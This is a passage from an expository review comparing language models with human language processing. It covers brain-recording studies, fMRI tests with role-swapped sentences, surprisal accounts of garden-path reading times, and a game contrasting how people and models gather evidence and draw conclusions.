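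In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three older kinds of model on moral judgements, on fMRI recordings of people making moral judgements, or on both. The models' match with the fMRI data did not improve significantly. Training on apparently relevant material can therefore fail to improve a brain score, which makes the gains in the MEG study a little more informative. It also means that if that study had found no gains, GPT-2 XL could still have lacked social knowledge.

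### Newer models and newer recordings

For Llama-2 7B, layer 3 predicted the recordings best, and the top properties were mostly about movement, objects and events. Emotion and social interaction were absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 may understand social situations better than GPT-2 XL does, which is plausible, but they would need to compare the two models' errors on social words to show it. The choice of layer could also explain the different list, since figurative language dropped off GPT-2 XL's list when the layer changed.

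The Llama-2 results look stronger than those for GPT-2 XL's last layer, with four of the top ten properties below p = 0.05. But if GPT-3 proposed 60 candidates, as in Zhong and colleagues' system, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance. The scores also depended heavily on wording. Three of the ten properties described physical action or movement in almost the same words, and their p-values were 0.005, 0.081 and 0.117.

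The replication's main contribution is to show that the physical theme recurs in a second model. However, both searches used the same recordings of the same readers, so any peculiarity of those recordings could appear in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low scores on physical reasoning in the study by Wu and colleagues also fit this theme, although those tests used images and video.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the full search with a current model and new readers. The closest extension is probably *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026). It uses prompting or fine-tuning to make six versions of a language model, each an "expert" in one kind of cognition, and pairs each with a different brain region. The researchers compared this pairing with all 720 ways of assigning the experts to the regions, using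 three existing fMRI datasets. This tests whether a kind of knowledge helps in the expected part of the brain, which the MEG study did not do. But the researchers chose the six kinds of cognition in advance, so their test does not replace an open search.

*The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) takes the opposite approach, training a model on brain activity from people watching the television series *Friends*, recorded in a region involved in social perception. The model became better at detecting sarcasm, even when all *Friends* clips were removed from the test, but not at predicting sentiment and emotion. One baseline was a model trained on the show without the brain data, so exposure to the show cannot explain the gain. This supports the idea that brain recordings contain social information that a model can lack, though apparently not all kinds.

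A new search would need more varied material. *Harry Potter* and the Moth stories are both narratives, and sentences in a narrative differ largely in who is there, what happens and how people feel. A search through them is likely to return emotions and events whatever the model's weaknesses are, and it would miss differences that appear only in, say, instructions or legal arguments.

Longer recordings already exist. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compares many language models with MEG recordings of people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. The study looks for similarities, but a researcher could search the same recordings for errors that several recent open-weight models share. Speech makes the controls harder because sound and speaking rate vary from word to word. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic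 Comprehension* (2026) lists acoustic features among the things that can contribute to a successful prediction, so the search would have to control for them as well as word position and word rate.

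## A brain imaging test with sentences that swap who did what

Stories rarely contain two sentences with the same words in different roles, so a search through story recordings would probably miss a model whose internal representations reflect which words are in a sentence but not much about who did what to whom. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote sentences to test for this weakness and compared several models with fMRI recordings and with people's ratings. The figures below come from the version revised in May 2026 after peer review.

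### Why ordinary text hides the difference

Kauf and colleagues (2024) had already found that the meanings of content words are responsible for most of the similarity between models and the brain, while word order and function words, such as "the" and "of", matter much less. They used the recordings from the two passage-reading experiments, 627 sentences in all, and changed only the text they gave the language model. They shuffled the words, removed some of them, or substituted a different sentence, then checked how well the model still predicted the brain's response to the original.

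This does not show that the brain ignores word order. In an ordinary passage, the words alone are usually enough to tell sentences apart, so a regression can do well without information about who did what. Sentence length and position, the simple features in Feghhi and colleagues' controls, may also explain some of the match that survived shuffling, because shuffling leaves them unchanged.

### Sentences that share their words

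Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Within a set, some sentences add details such as a time or place, some replace a word, and some swap roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs, 918 of them within the same set.

The simplest model in the study gives every word a fixed list of numbers and averages the lists, leaving out words such as "the" and "to". Suppose the lists are (4, 1) for "cameraman", (1, 3) for "brought", (0, 5) for "equipment" and (3, 3) for "director". The average is (2, 3) whether the cameraman or the director does the bringing, so this model represents the two sentences identically.

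### The competing models

The second kind of model is the transformer, the design behind current language models. The main result averages the correlations of five transformers: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers. The researchers had named these five in a preregistration, a public plan for the study. They tested 21 models of all kinds. According to Infobae, the study compared eight transformers, which may be the total number of transformers tested.

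The third model is a graph of semantic roles, which label the part each person or thing plays in an event. For "The nurse thanked the pilot", the graph links "thank" to "nurse" with a label for the person acting and to "pilot" with a label for the person affected. The more of these labelled links two sentences share, the more similar they are.

The fourth combines role labels with word meanings. GPT-4 first assigns the parts of each sentence to eight roles, including the verb, the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is affected). The method then compares the lists of numbers representing the two verbs, the two agents and so on. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and lower for less similar ones. Each role that appears in both sentences scores 0.5 plus the cosine similarity. The overall score is a weighted average, with a weight of 3 for the verb and 2 each for the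 agent and the patient.

Suppose the cosine similarity between "nurse" and "pilot" is 0.3. If they swap roles, the verb scores 1.5 and the agent and patient score 0.8 each. Counting only these three roles, the overall score is

(3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8) / 7 = 1.1

The table compares this with replacing the pilot by a doctor, again with a cosine similarity of 0.3 between the two words.

| Compared with "The nurse thanked the pilot" | Word averages | Hybrid |
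|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | 1 | 1.5 |
| "The nurse thanked the doctor" | Below 1 | 1.3 |
| "The pilot thanked the nurse" | 1 | 1.1 |

Word averages make the original sentence more similar to the swapped sentence than to the one with the doctor, while the hybrid makes it more similar to the one with the doctor. The study tests which similarity ranking is closer to the one in the brain.

### What the scans and ratings showed

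The researchers scanned 39 people but excluded seven who did badly on comprehension questions and two who moved too much. The other 30 read the sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most hospital scanners. Most of them saw each sentence four times. The researchers used RSA to compare each reader's brain activity with each model, adjusting for differences in sentence length.

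They also recruited 502 people online to rate how similar two sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7, and kept the 486 who passed the attention checks. Pairs from the same set had about 22 ratings each, and the other pairs had about six each.

| Model | Brain (language regions), 918 pairs | Ratings, 918 pairs | Ratings, all 5,778 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word averages | −0.204 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
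| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 | 0.568 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 | Lower than transformers |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 | Lowest of the four |

The often-quoted values of about −0.05 for transformers and 0.07 for the hybrid therefore cover all 918 pairs from the same set, including those where a sentence only gained a detail or had a word replaced. When a reviewer asked for a separate analysis of the role-swapped pairs, Fodor and colleagues declined because it would have used far fewer pairs and they wanted to know how each model ranks swaps against other changes. Their evidence that swaps cause the mismatch comes from plots of individual pairs, where transformers give swapped pairs about the same similarity as pairs with a replaced word or an added detail.

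The negative correlation for word averages follows from the test's design. Swapping roles keeps the words but changes the meaning, while adding details changes the words but keeps most of the meaning. A model that goes only by words will rank many of these pairs in nearly the reverse order of a system that goes by roles. Transformers fall between the two. As the researchers had predicted, the hybrid matched the brain best and word averages worst, though the difference between the hybrid and the graph was not significant.

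On all 5,778 pairs, transformers matched the ratings better than the other three models did, but they did not match the brain data best. All four models correlated positively with the brain data, and the correlations for transformers and word averages differed by only 0.001. The hybrid's correlation was 0.009 higher than the transformers', and the graph model's was 0.043 higher than the hybrid's. In most of these pairs, the two sentences come from different sets and share few words, so even word averages can tell the sentences apart.

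Individual transformers also differed from the average. On the 918 pairs, DefSent was the only transformer without a negative correlation. In Llama 3, which the researchers examined layer by layer, correlations were strongly negative in the first two layers, slightly positive in the next two, and negative again in the later ones. One of those early layers matched the brain better than any other model across the full set of 5,778 pairs, but the researchers think the early layers mostly reflect the length and appearance of the sentences.

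### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published the reviews of *When word order matters* with the researchers' replies. Its editors called the finding valuable and the evidence solid, though they thought some analyses could be more thorough.

The correlations are very small. Squaring 0.070 gives 0.005, so the hybrid accounts for about half a percent of the variation in how the brain data rank the pairs. Fodor and colleagues point to noise in the fMRI data, which would also explain why the correlations with the ratings are so much higher. But they give no noise ceiling with these results, so it is hard to say how much explainable variation the hybrid misses. The ranking of the models is more secure. The hybrid's lead of 0.115 over the transformers was highly significant across the 30 readers, and the same ranking appeared in every part of the brain's language network.

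A second objection is that the results may partly reflect how the sentences look. Replacing one word leaves most of a sentence visually unchanged, while swapping roles moves several words, so even a brain area that responded only to shapes could show a larger difference for the swapped sentence. A reviewer noted that the models with explicit roles matched the visual cortex especially well, and that their match elsewhere shrank after a control for visual similarity. Fodor and colleagues had added this control in the revision, using the similarities between the visual cortex's responses to the sentences. They reply that it lowered the transformers' correlations much more than the hybrid's, which makes a purely visual explanation of the hybrid's lead unlikely.

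However, the control cannot separate a word's role from its position. Every sentence is in the active voice, so the person acting always comes before the verb. A brain region that tracked only the order of the nouns would produce much the same pattern. Passive sentences, such as "The pilot was thanked by the nurse", would separate the two.

The results also depend on the similarity measure. The same role graphs matched the brain data fairly well when Fodor and colleagues counted shared links, but poorly when they used a more complex measure. A second hybrid, which took its roles from the graphs instead of from GPT-4, also did badly. The researchers say that each correlation describes a model together with its similarity measure, and that this is mostly unavoidable when the models are so different. They tried a second measure for the transformers and got similar results. But both measures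 combine all of a transformer's numbers in a fixed way, while the hybrid's formula gives extra weight to the main roles. The researchers took those weights from an earlier study rather than tuning them to the brain data, but a transformer might also do better if its role information had more weight.

The most serious problem is that people's own ratings had a correlation close to zero with the brain data on the 918 pairs, below the hybrid's and above the transformers'. The ratings were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.954, so noise in them cannot explain this. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different. The raters saw two similar sentences side by side and were told to consider the individual words, while the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. This may well be right, but if so, the brain data do not directly measure how similar people judge two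 sentences to be. The transformers' negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that they represent meaning differently from people.

The ratings are separate evidence that the models differ from people. People rated swapped sentences as less similar than OpenAI's model did but more similar than the hybrid did, so the hybrid seems to give roles too much weight.

### Asking GPT-4 directly

At a reviewer's suggestion, Fodor and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate every pair from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.838 on the 918 pairs and 0.616 on all pairs, higher than any other model in the study.

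GPT-4 had several advantages in this test. It was given almost the same instructions as the human raters about what to consider, and it received both sentences together, so it could compare who did what in each. In the other test, each transformer processed the sentences one at a time, and a fixed formula then compared the resulting numbers. GPT-4 is also more capable than most of the five transformers. A press account, *Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей*, says that GPT-4 rated the sentences better than its internal representations would suggest, but the researchers had no access to those representations.

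In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain why prompting and internal similarity can give different answers. A prompt places extra demands on the model, and the model may answer correctly by using a shortcut. Measuring internal similarity avoids both problems, but it shows only how much a kind of information affects the whole representation.

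A model's representations can therefore encode who did what even if their similarity depends mostly on the words. Suppose a model represents a sentence with ten numbers, each 1 or −1. Nine depend on the words and the tenth on which noun is the agent. Swapping the roles changes only the tenth number, so the cosine similarity to the original is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If replacing "pilot" with "doctor" changes three of the word numbers, the similarity is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The sentence with swapped roles is closer to the original than the sentence with a new noun, even though the tenth number always identifies the agent.

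Denning and colleagues found something similar in four models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that keeps the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that swaps them ("The author saved the lawyer"). The similarity between the models' representations depended on whether the grammar matched, and swapping the roles made little difference. People's similarity ratings did reflect the roles. The researchers found little role information in any subset of the numbers in the representations, but some attention heads reliably tracked who did what in both active and passive sentences. Because the study includes passives, word position cannot explain its result as easily as it might explain the fMRI result.

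Newer models appear to hold much role information. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes tests of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks, including turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers built a formula that stores several words together with their roles, then replaced the model's own representations with the formula's output. GPT-OSS did the tasks almost as accurately as before.

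They also changed the roles in models' internal representations of sentences, according to The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*. For instance, they moved "smart" from the poet to the spy in the representation of "The spy helped the smart poet", and the model then behaved as if it had read "The smart spy helped the poet". Such changes worked about 90% of the time, which is strong evidence that models use role information. This probably doesn't conflict with the results of Fodor and colleagues, who write that their results "do not show that transformers fail to represent syntactic or semantic role information".

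The brain may not keep roles as separate as the hybrid does, either. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (Lalisse and Smolensky, 2021) reanalysed fMRI data on sentences like "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat", and concluded that the brain patterns linking words to different roles overlap in space. The hybrid is therefore better evidence that roles affect the brain's response than of how the brain stores them.

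None of these studies measured a single model's prompted ratings and internal similarities along with people's brain activity for the same sentences. A large open-weight model would make this possible. If its prompted ratings agreed with people's but its internal similarities still reflected the words rather than who did what, the gap between the two could not be due to comparing different models. A regression that could give extra weight to the role information would then show whether that information helps predict the brain recordings.

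## Where reading difficulty exceeds what word prediction explains

Readers sometimes misread who did what partway through a sentence and have to correct themselves. In "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset with her", most people first assume that the girl phoned the instructor. That leaves "was" without a subject, and they slow down. A comma after "phoned" usually prevents the mistake. The version without the comma is a garden-path sentence, and the extra time it takes to read is the garden-path effect.

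Language models also give "was" a lower probability when the comma is missing, but people slow down far more than expected from the models' probabilities. Researchers disagree about why. The models' predictions may differ from people's, or reading difficulty may depend on more than prediction.

### From probability to reading time

The surprisal of a word, measured in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal.

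Suppose that with the comma, "was" has a probability of 0.01, because many other words could come next. Without the comma, suppose a reader gives a 1% chance to the structure in which "the instructor" begins a new clause. The word "was" fits only that structure, so its probability falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and its surprisal rises from 6.64 to 13.29 bits. The extra 6.64 bits come entirely from the structures that "was" rules out. Levy showed that surprisal also measures how far a reader's beliefs about the structure shift when a word arrives. This theory explains garden-path sentences without a separate mechanism. An older view is that readers commit to one or a few structures and have to rebuild the sentence when none of them fits, which psychologists call reanalysis.

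To test surprisal theory, researchers first measure how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences. If each bit adds 3 ms, the extra 6.64 bits should slow readers by about 20 ms. If readers slow down by 200 ms instead, surprisal explains a tenth of the effect. Explaining all of it would take 67 extra bits, or a probability about 10²⁰ times lower. Researchers take the probabilities from language models because asking people to guess the next word cannot measure such low ones. Even millions of participants might never guess "was".

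van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, ran this test on three kinds of garden path. The human data came from self-paced reading, in which participants press a key to reveal each word and hide the one before it. Difficulty with a word often delays the next few key presses too, so the researchers averaged the slowdown over three words.

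| Kind | Garden-path sentence | Clear version | Slowdown in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "that" | The employees understood the contract would be changed very soon | "understood that the contract" | 15 ms |
| Missing comma | Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset | "phoned, the instructor" | 28 ms |
| Reduced relative | The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid | "soldiers who were warned" | 22 ms |

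The probabilities came from a recurrent neural network, an older design than the transformer, trained on Wikipedia. Each bit of surprisal added about 2 ms to reading time in ordinary sentences. At that rate, the network predicted a slowdown for all three kinds of garden path, but a much smaller one than people showed. Wikipedia's long sentences might have exposed the network to too much difficult grammar, so the researchers trained another on soap opera dialogue and got similar results.

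An error in the 2 ms figure could make every prediction too small, but it could not change their order. The networks predicted more difficulty from a missing "that" than from a missing comma, but people had more difficulty with the missing comma.

Huang and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with about 2,000 people and 24 sets of sentences. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) report in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that surprisal predicted only a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown.

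### Larger models and ordinary text

If weak models were the reason some reading difficulty goes unexplained, stronger models should predict reading times better, as they did in studies up to about 2020. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite among 17 transformers from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. In each family, the fit to reading times became worse with every increase in model size.

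Oh and Schuler then found that the reading times predicted from larger models were too short for nouns, adjectives and especially names, and too long for some grammatical words, such as conjunctions. They suspected that large models had learned facts and phrases that most readers don't know. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where a model is likely to predict "Tupelo" but many readers don't know the city.

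Larger models are often trained on more data too. Oh and Schuler thought that beyond a certain point the number of parameters mattered more than the data, but they did not vary the two separately. Oh (2023) did, in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, and concluded that the amount of training data was mainly responsible. Most models of a contemporary size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens. This is far less than the 15 trillion words Oh and Linzen give for Llama 3, but about twenty times the 100 million words they estimate an English-speaking child has met by age twelve.

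Oh and Linzen argue that current models are too good at prediction to stand in for readers. A transformer stores more facts than a person does and can use any earlier word in the text. People forget earlier words, and they struggle to find the subject of "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". Oh and Linzen suggest that memory might also explain the difficulty of garden-path sentences, because a model may keep several possible structures available where a reader has kept only one.

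Oh and Linzen propose training models on 100 million words or fewer, weakening the models' access to earlier words, and removing facts that most readers don't know. Because most of the existing evidence is correlational, they also want experiments in which researchers record people's reading times and ask the same people what they know. Limiting a model's access to earlier words has improved its fit to reading times in several studies, but Oh and Linzen also cite a 2025 study by Thamma and Heilbron in which a fleeting, human-like memory made the fit worse.

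Superhuman knowledge convincingly explains the errors on names, but it is a less obvious explanation for the errors on garden-path sentences, which contain ordinary words and no obscure facts. The smallest GPT-2 was the best of its family at fitting reading times on ordinary text, but it predicts less than a fifth of the garden-path slowdown in the data from Huang and colleagues.

### Forward reading and rereading

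Self-paced reading gives one time per word and does not let people look back. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, a study published in August that also involved Oh and Linzen, recorded the eyes of 368 people who could read each sentence as they liked. The sentences were the ones Huang and colleagues had used. They included the three kinds of garden path and three other difficult constructions:

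- relative clauses such as "the bus driver who the kids followed", compared with "who followed the kids"
- agreement errors such as "the schedules deserves"
- clauses that go with the more distant of two nouns, as in "the chauffeur of the CEOs who is reckless"

The researchers calculated 409 sets of surprisal values. The models included GPT-2, the Pythia family at many stages of training, recurrent networks, networks that build an explicit grammatical structure, and models that randomly drop earlier words from their context. For each set, the researchers estimated the effect of one bit of surprisal on 40 ordinary sentences, then used that estimate to predict the effect of the difficult sentences.

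The researchers did this for four measures of eye movement. Forward reading time is how long the eyes stay on a word before moving right. The rate of going back is how often they move left. The other two measures apply only when the eyes move left. One is the time spent on the word before that move, and the other is the total time until the eyes get past the word, including rereading. The table shows three of these measures, averaged over the three kinds of garden path, at the word that reveals the mistake and at the word after it.

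| Measure | Word | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Revealing word | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Forward reading time | Next word | +16 ms | +12 ms |
| Rate of going back | Revealing word | +92% | +8% |
| Rate of going back | Next word | +102% | +21% |
| Total time when the eyes went back | Revealing word | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| Total time when the eyes went back | Next word | +584 ms | +29 ms |

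On the fourth measure, the time spent on a word before going back, people slowed by 51 ms, but the closest prediction was 6 ms. Relative clauses gave a similar contrast. When readers moved forward, they slowed by 17 ms at "the" in "who the kids followed", and GPT-2 predicted 14 ms. At "kids", readers went back 154% more often than in the easier version, but the closest prediction was 24%.

The agreement on forward reading is imprecise. The human slowdown of 17 ms has a 95% interval from 6 to 27 ms, so quite different predictions would also have fitted. In reduced relatives, forward reading slowed by 33 ms at the next word, three times GPT-2's prediction. This kind of uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap in rereading.

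No single curve relating surprisal to reading time, even one that gets steeper for very unexpected words, can account for both ordinary and garden-path sentences. Timkey and colleagues tested this by comparing words with equal surprisal under GPT-2. When a word had a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits and readers went back from the next word, the total time was 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences.

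They also calculated that, even at a generous 12.4 ms per bit, the garden-path version would need about 34 extra bits of surprisal to reach 419 ms, their low-end estimate of the human effect. In the model with the strongest effect per bit, the highest surprisal of any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits.

Models with more parameters or more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, so newer models would probably do no better on this test. The models that forget earlier words also predicted smaller effects than people show. This is evidence against memory limits as the explanation for garden-path effects, although there may be more realistic ways to limit a model's memory.

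Timkey and colleagues infer that the models' expectations are roughly like people's, because those expectations account for forward reading. They attribute the remaining difficulty to readers noticing that they have misread a sentence's structure and correcting their interpretation, which happens only some of the time.

### Tuning GPT-2 on reading times

Yoshida and colleagues question whether the failure of existing models shows that the theory is wrong, because another model might succeed however many have failed. They tried to make such a model by fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-2 on the self-paced reading times from Huang and colleagues.

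At each training step, a regression on the words outside the difficult region estimates how reading time depends on surprisal and on simpler features, such as word length. The researchers use it to predict the reading time of nearly every word, then adjust GPT-2's parameters to reduce the errors. The quantity they minimise is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (RT − x_θ · β)² + λ‖β − β₀‖²

Here θ stands for GPT-2's parameters, N for the number of words and RT for the average reading time of a word. The list x_θ contains the surprisal of that word and the two before it, along with the simpler features, and β contains the regression weights. β₀ contains the weights before tuning, and λ, set to 100, controls how strongly the loss penalises departures from them. Without this penalty, tuning could lower the surprisal of all the other words, which would raise the number of milliseconds per bit and inflate the predicted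 slowdown.

The researchers tuned and tested each model 23 times. Each time, they held out one pair of sentences of each kind and trained only on pairs that shared neither the ambiguous verb nor any word in the difficult region with the held-out pairs. As in the earlier studies, they predicted the held-out slowdowns using an effect of surprisal estimated from ordinary sentences. The table shows how much of the human slowdown GPT-2 small predicted at the word after the revealing one.

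| Kind of garden path | Before tuning | Tuned on all three kinds | Tuned on this kind only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "that" | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| Missing comma | 15% | 73% | 54% |
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% | 67% |

Tuning on all three kinds of garden-path sentence also put them in the right order of difficulty. The improvement extended to kinds not used in tuning. After tuning only on reduced relatives, GPT-2 small predicted a slowdown of 51.5 ms for a missing "that", up from 9.6 ms and close to the full human effect. For a missing comma, its prediction rose from 18.1 to 48.9 ms, still well short of the human effect. The model may have learned something general about garden paths, or tuning may simply have raised the surprisal of unexpected verbs.

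The tuned models also fitted reading times on three collections of ordinary text better than the originals, but they became worse at predicting the text itself. GPT-2 small's perplexity on one collection rose from 53 to 80, so predicting the next word became as hard as choosing among 80 equally likely words instead of 53. Its accuracy on a grammar test fell only from 82% to 80%.

Tuning's success on garden paths would mean little if tuning could reproduce any kind of slowdown, so Yoshida and colleagues also tried it on relative clauses. People read the verb more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". Most researchers attribute this to the distance between the verb and "the reporter", which a reader has to keep in memory, rather than to predictability. The best tuned model captured only 22% of this slowdown, and tuning mostly worsened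 the fit to ordinary text. The MEG study by Zhou and colleagues had no such control.

The control was not quite equivalent, however, because the researchers included the surprisal of the preceding words for garden paths but not for relative clauses. Including that surprisal might have helped, since "the senator" is itself hard to predict. A lack of training data is a less likely reason for the failure, because tuning on one kind of garden path used about as many sentence pairs and worked much better.

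Yoshida and colleagues point out that their own result raises a problem for testing surprisal theory. If researchers may tune a model on the slowdowns that the theory is meant to explain, it is hard to imagine a result that would refute it. They suggest testing the theory only with models trained in a way that resembles human experience, perhaps on a realistic amount of natural text. Another option is to look for evidence in the brain that readers keep several structures in mind at once.

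### Whether the two results conflict

Timkey and colleagues found that untuned models fail to predict rereading, while Yoshida and colleagues found that a tuned model can predict most of the slowdown in self-paced reading. These findings don't directly contradict each other. In self-paced reading, people who notice a mistake cannot look back, so their key-press times include any time spent repairing the sentence as well as the time spent recognising words. A model tuned on these times will account for the repair time by giving words lower probabilities, whether or not people found the words that improbable.

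For GPT-2 small, tuning multiplied the predicted slowdown by roughly four to ten. If it did the same with the eye-tracking data, the predicted slowdown for forward reading would rise from 12 ms to about 50 to 120 ms, but people slowed by only 17 ms. The tuned probabilities that work for self-paced reading would then be wrong for forward reading. This estimate is rough because the effect of each bit of surprisal on reading time would have to be measured again for the tuned model. Both studies used the same set of garden-path sentences, so running the tuned models on the eye-tracking data would be an easy and useful check.

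A defender of surprisal theory could reply that the forward readings are a biased sample. Readers who expected the wrong structure were more likely to look back, so the remaining cases probably include many in which the reader happened to expect the right one and did not find the revealing word very surprising. The good fit on forward reading would then be weak evidence of what the average reader expected.

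### How often readers go wrong, and what it costs

An average slowdown of 200 ms could mean that every reader slowed by 200 ms, or that 40% slowed by 500 ms and the rest not at all. In *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) separated how likely readers are to misread a sentence from how much a misreading slows them down. They combined six experiments, including the one by Huang and colleagues. Some used eye tracking or self-paced reading, with or without the option of going back. In another, participants built each sentence by choosing between two possible next words.

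Their statistical model treats the reading times as coming from a mixture of trial types. A participant may not be paying attention, may read the sentence correctly the first time, or may misread it and then try to repair the misreading by rereading or stopping to think. When these data are available, the model also uses whether people went back and how they answered a question at the end, such as "Did the team train the striker?" after "While the team trained the striker wondered". Some of the model's estimates follow, as 95% intervals.

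| Estimate | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of misreading a clear sentence | 18–20% |
| Extra chance of misreading a garden-path sentence | 42–55 percentage points |
| Immediate cost of a misreading | 11–18 ms |
| Further cost of repairing it without going back | 441–494 ms |
| Chance that a repair without going back succeeds | 40–43% |
| Chance that a repair by rereading succeeds | 67–74% |

By these estimates, a misreading itself adds very little reading time, and nearly all the extra time goes into repair. The immediate slowdown is close to the 17 ms that Timkey and colleagues found for forward reading. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the estimates come from different experiments and measures, but it fits the idea that readers slow down a little on most trials and a lot on some.

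Paape and colleagues then tested how well different models predicted data they had not been fitted to. Compared with a simple baseline, surprisal from GPT-2 small improved the log-likelihood by 2,191 and the mixture model improved it by 9,114. Combining the two improved it by 9,453, so surprisal improves prediction even when the model accounts for repair. The mixture model did best on trials with long reading times or rereading. Part of its lead could come from flexibility, because a mixture can fit occasional very long reading times whatever their cause.

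The mixture model also overestimates how often people understand a garden-path sentence after rereading it, and its misreading rate of almost one in five for clear sentences seems high. The comparison doesn't settle the dispute with Yoshida and colleagues, because the competing model used GPT-2 without tuning. The combined model also allowed surprisal to affect reading times but not the chance of a misreading. A version in which surprisal determined how often people are misled, and repair determined how much that slows them down, might fit better than either.

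Tracking where people look when they reread provides a test that doesn't depend on having the right word probabilities. In *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis*, Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026) showed 200 people sentences such as "The boy licked the big round ball into the net", where "licked" is probably a mistake for "kicked". A matching sentence ended in "lollipop with delight" instead. The text was blurred except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's position showed what people were reading. Readers tended to go back to the word that was probably wrong.

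The two sentences are identical up to "round", so any model that computes probabilities from left to right gives "licked" the same surprisal in both, however it is tuned. High surprisal at "ball" might explain why a reader goes back, but not why the reader goes to "licked". Clark and colleagues could account for the pattern with a program that takes its word probabilities from GPT-2 and can revise its estimate of what an earlier word was. But their sentences contain apparent errors, not misleading grammar, and the evidence is mixed on whether people reread garden-path sentences in such a targeted way.

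## Differences in reasoning choices, errors and effort

Average reading times did not separate how often readers make mistakes from how much each mistake slows them down. Average scores on reasoning tasks can be misleading in the same way, because a person and a model with the same score may make mistakes at different steps.

### Gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that measures two steps separately. The player has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. Only this answer earns points, so the presses provide evidence. In each round, the game hides up to three buttons at random, which sometimes forces players to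 press one that isn't their favourite.

The researchers recruited 50 people for a one-hour competition, and 46 of them finished all 100 games. Models played a text version with matching instructions. Eight of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played at both low and high reasoning effort.

The researchers compared all players with an optimal agent that uses Bayes' rule. The agent gives every button a starting weight of 1. Each red multiplies a button's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Dividing a button's weight by the sum of all four gives the probability that it is the biased one. In one game from the study, A showed red on 3 of 4 presses, C on 5 of 7, and B and D on 1 of 2 each. The weights are 1.17 for A, 0.76 for C and 0.36 each for B and D, so A has a probability of 44% and C has 29%. The agent correctly answers A, although C showed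 red more times.

The best way to gather evidence in this game is also to press whichever available button has the highest probability. An agent that does this and then answers optimally wins 67.8% of games. It can't win every game because the colours are sometimes misleading.

The researchers split a player's shortfall into two parts by calculating a hybrid score, which keeps the player's presses but replaces the final answer with the optimal one. The sampling loss is the optimal agent's score minus the hybrid score, and the inference loss is the hybrid score minus the player's actual score.

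| | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Eight models, low effort | 8.0 | 13.9 | 46% |
| The same models, extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |

The low-effort row averages the paper's figures for individual models, and the models' percentages are calculated from the losses. With extended reasoning, the models won about as often as people but lost most of their points through their choice of presses (sampling loss). People chose their presses almost optimally and lost most of their points on the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose sampling loss was not significantly higher than people's.

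Extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points and the sampling loss by only 3.0. This is partly because the models had less to gain on sampling, but the inference loss also fell by a larger proportion, almost four-fifths compared with just over a third. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS 20B with high effort wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per sampling round and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

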